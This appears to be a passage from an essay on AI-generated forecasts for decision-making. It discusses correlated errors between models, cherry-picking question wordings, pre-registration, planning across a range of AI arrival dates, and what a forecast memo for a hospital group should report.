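FutureSearch and Preseen both rated the treaty very unlikely, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Competing products may run on the same model, and even different models learn from much of the same text and find many of the same articles online. If commentators have been too pessimistic about cooperation with China, every model trained on their writing may underestimate the chance of it.

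Agreement between two models is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same errors. Suppose each model badly underestimates a risk on 20% of questions and is about right on the rest. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4% of questions and both right on 64%, so when they agree, the chance that they are wrong is 4/68, or about 6%. Now suppose that when one model makes this error, the other also makes it 80% of the time. Both will be wrong on 16% of questions and both right on 76%, so agreement lowers the chance of error only from 20% to about 17%.

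The 80% figure is invented. A user could estimate the real one by checking how often two systems missed in the same direction on resolved questions, though this might not tell them much about longer-term questions. Adding a third model that learned from the same text wouldn't help much. It would be better to consult someone with different information, such as a diplomat who has negotiated with both governments, and to get their estimate before showing them the models' answers.

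Alexander suggests using prediction markets to settle disagreements between AI forecasters, since the more accurate systems should take money from the others. That could work for elections, but traders betting on a treaty that might come in 2040 would have to wait many years for their money. If most of them use similar models, the price will also contain the errors those models share.

### Choosing the answer by choosing the question

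Cheap forecasts make it easy to keep asking until a model gives the desired answer. In the invented example from the discussion of measurement, the standard deviation in log-odds is 0.30 between wordings and 0.50 between identical runs. If someone whose model would typically answer 10% tries ten wordings once each and keeps the highest answer, that answer will average about 21%. At $8 each, the ten forecasts cost $80, and the highest makes a bad investment in backup systems look good. Repeating each wording many times would remove the noise between identical runs, but the highest of the ten averages would still be about 15%.

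An analyst can bias a forecast without being dishonest. If an answer is surprising, they may suspect that the question was unclear, reword it, and stop when the answer seems reasonable. If they reword only the questions that gave surprising answers, the final forecast moves towards what they already believed.

The remedy is for the team to write down the question wordings, the resolution criteria, the model, the number of runs and the method of combining the answers before running any of the questions. It also records in advance what it will do if the answers fall above the threshold, below it or on both sides. Then it reports every answer. If a question turns out to be ambiguous, the team can correct it but should also publish the old version and its answer.

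Fixing the questions in advance stops people from selecting them by their answers, but people can still write biased questions. For the treaty, a supporter and a sceptic could each write half of the wordings, and either could reject any version that asks about a different event.

Finnveden gives another reason to commit early. People may happily invest in a new method of finding the truth while they expect it to support their beliefs, then oppose it once they learn that it contradicts them. A funder and a grantee who disagree about a project are therefore most likely to accept the same test before either knows the result. This argument is based on how people behave rather than on an experiment with AI forecasts, but committing early takes very little effort.

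### One date or a range of dates

Many plans for AI start from a single date, such as the median year for AGI. This can lead to bad decisions even when the date is the best available estimate. Suppose a funder has the following forecast for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did:

| Arrival | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 25% |
| 2030 or 2031 | 15% |
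| 2032 to 2039 | 30% |
| 2040 or later | 30% |

The funder is considering two projects, each costing 2 and gaining 10 if it succeeds. An emergency plan for governments is useful only if transformative AI arrives before 2030. A training programme for safety researchers is useful only if it arrives in 2032 or later, because the students need five years.

Over the whole range of forecast dates, the emergency plan has an expected gain of 25% × 10 = 2.5 and the training programme 60% × 10 = 6, so both are worth more than they cost. If there is only enough money for one, the programme is the better choice. A funder who plans only for the median, about 2034, will fund just the programme, and one who plans only for 2028 will fund just the emergency plan.

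The range also makes it easier to see which decisions depend on the wording. If rewording the question lowers the forecast chance of arrival before 2030 from 25% to 17%, the emergency plan is no longer worth its cost. The training programme remains worthwhile unless the chance of arrival in 2032 or later falls below 20%, which would take a very large shift. A funder who has only a single date may switch from one project to the other when the question changes. This could easily happen, since AI researchers gave dates 17 years apart depending on whether the survey asked for years or probabilities.

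Planning for a range of arrival dates means giving some weight to how different the world would be if AI arrived late. By 2040 there will be other governments, other leading companies and probably other ways of building AI. A plan that depends on today's officials is therefore less useful for the later periods, while general training and research remain more useful. Planning for a range doesn't mean treating every date as equally likely or picking whichever plausible date is most convenient.

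### What a forecast memo should report

A memo should let its readers see whether a different wording would have changed the decision. For the hospital group, it might contain the following:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision and threshold | Buy backup systems for $2 million if the chance of an attack is above 20% |
| Event | An AI system carries out a cyberattack that closes at least one of our hospitals for 24 hours or more before 1 January 2029 |
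| Forecaster | Name and version of the model, date of the runs, and websites excluded from its search |
| Assumptions | The hospitals keep their current security; the forecast allows for continued progress in AI |
| Procedure | Eight wordings, fixed before the first run, with ten runs of each |
| Results | Averages from 12% to 31%, depending on the wording; 20% when combined in log-odds |
| Noise | Repeating one wording typically changes a single answer by four percentage points |
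| Excluded answers | One further wording gave 44%, but it had a later deadline |
| Other evidence | A security consultant estimated 15% before seeing the model's forecasts |
| Conclusion | The forecast doesn't settle the choice; pay for a security audit, then decide |

The entry on the event would also need to define how much of the attack the AI system has to carry out itself. If the managers override the forecast, the memo should give their reason and say whether they wrote it down before or after seeing the answer.

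The managers should also make their own estimates before they open the memo, so that they don't anchor on the model's number. Scenario planning is valuable partly because it brings experts and decision makers together to think about what might happen. Harford fears AI forecasts could remove this benefit, and estimating first helps preserve it. A manager who has estimated 5% and then reads 20% has a reason to ask what the model's number is based on. The managers might discover, for instance, that the model had information about attacks on similar hospitals, or that it had none about the group replacing its old computers last year.
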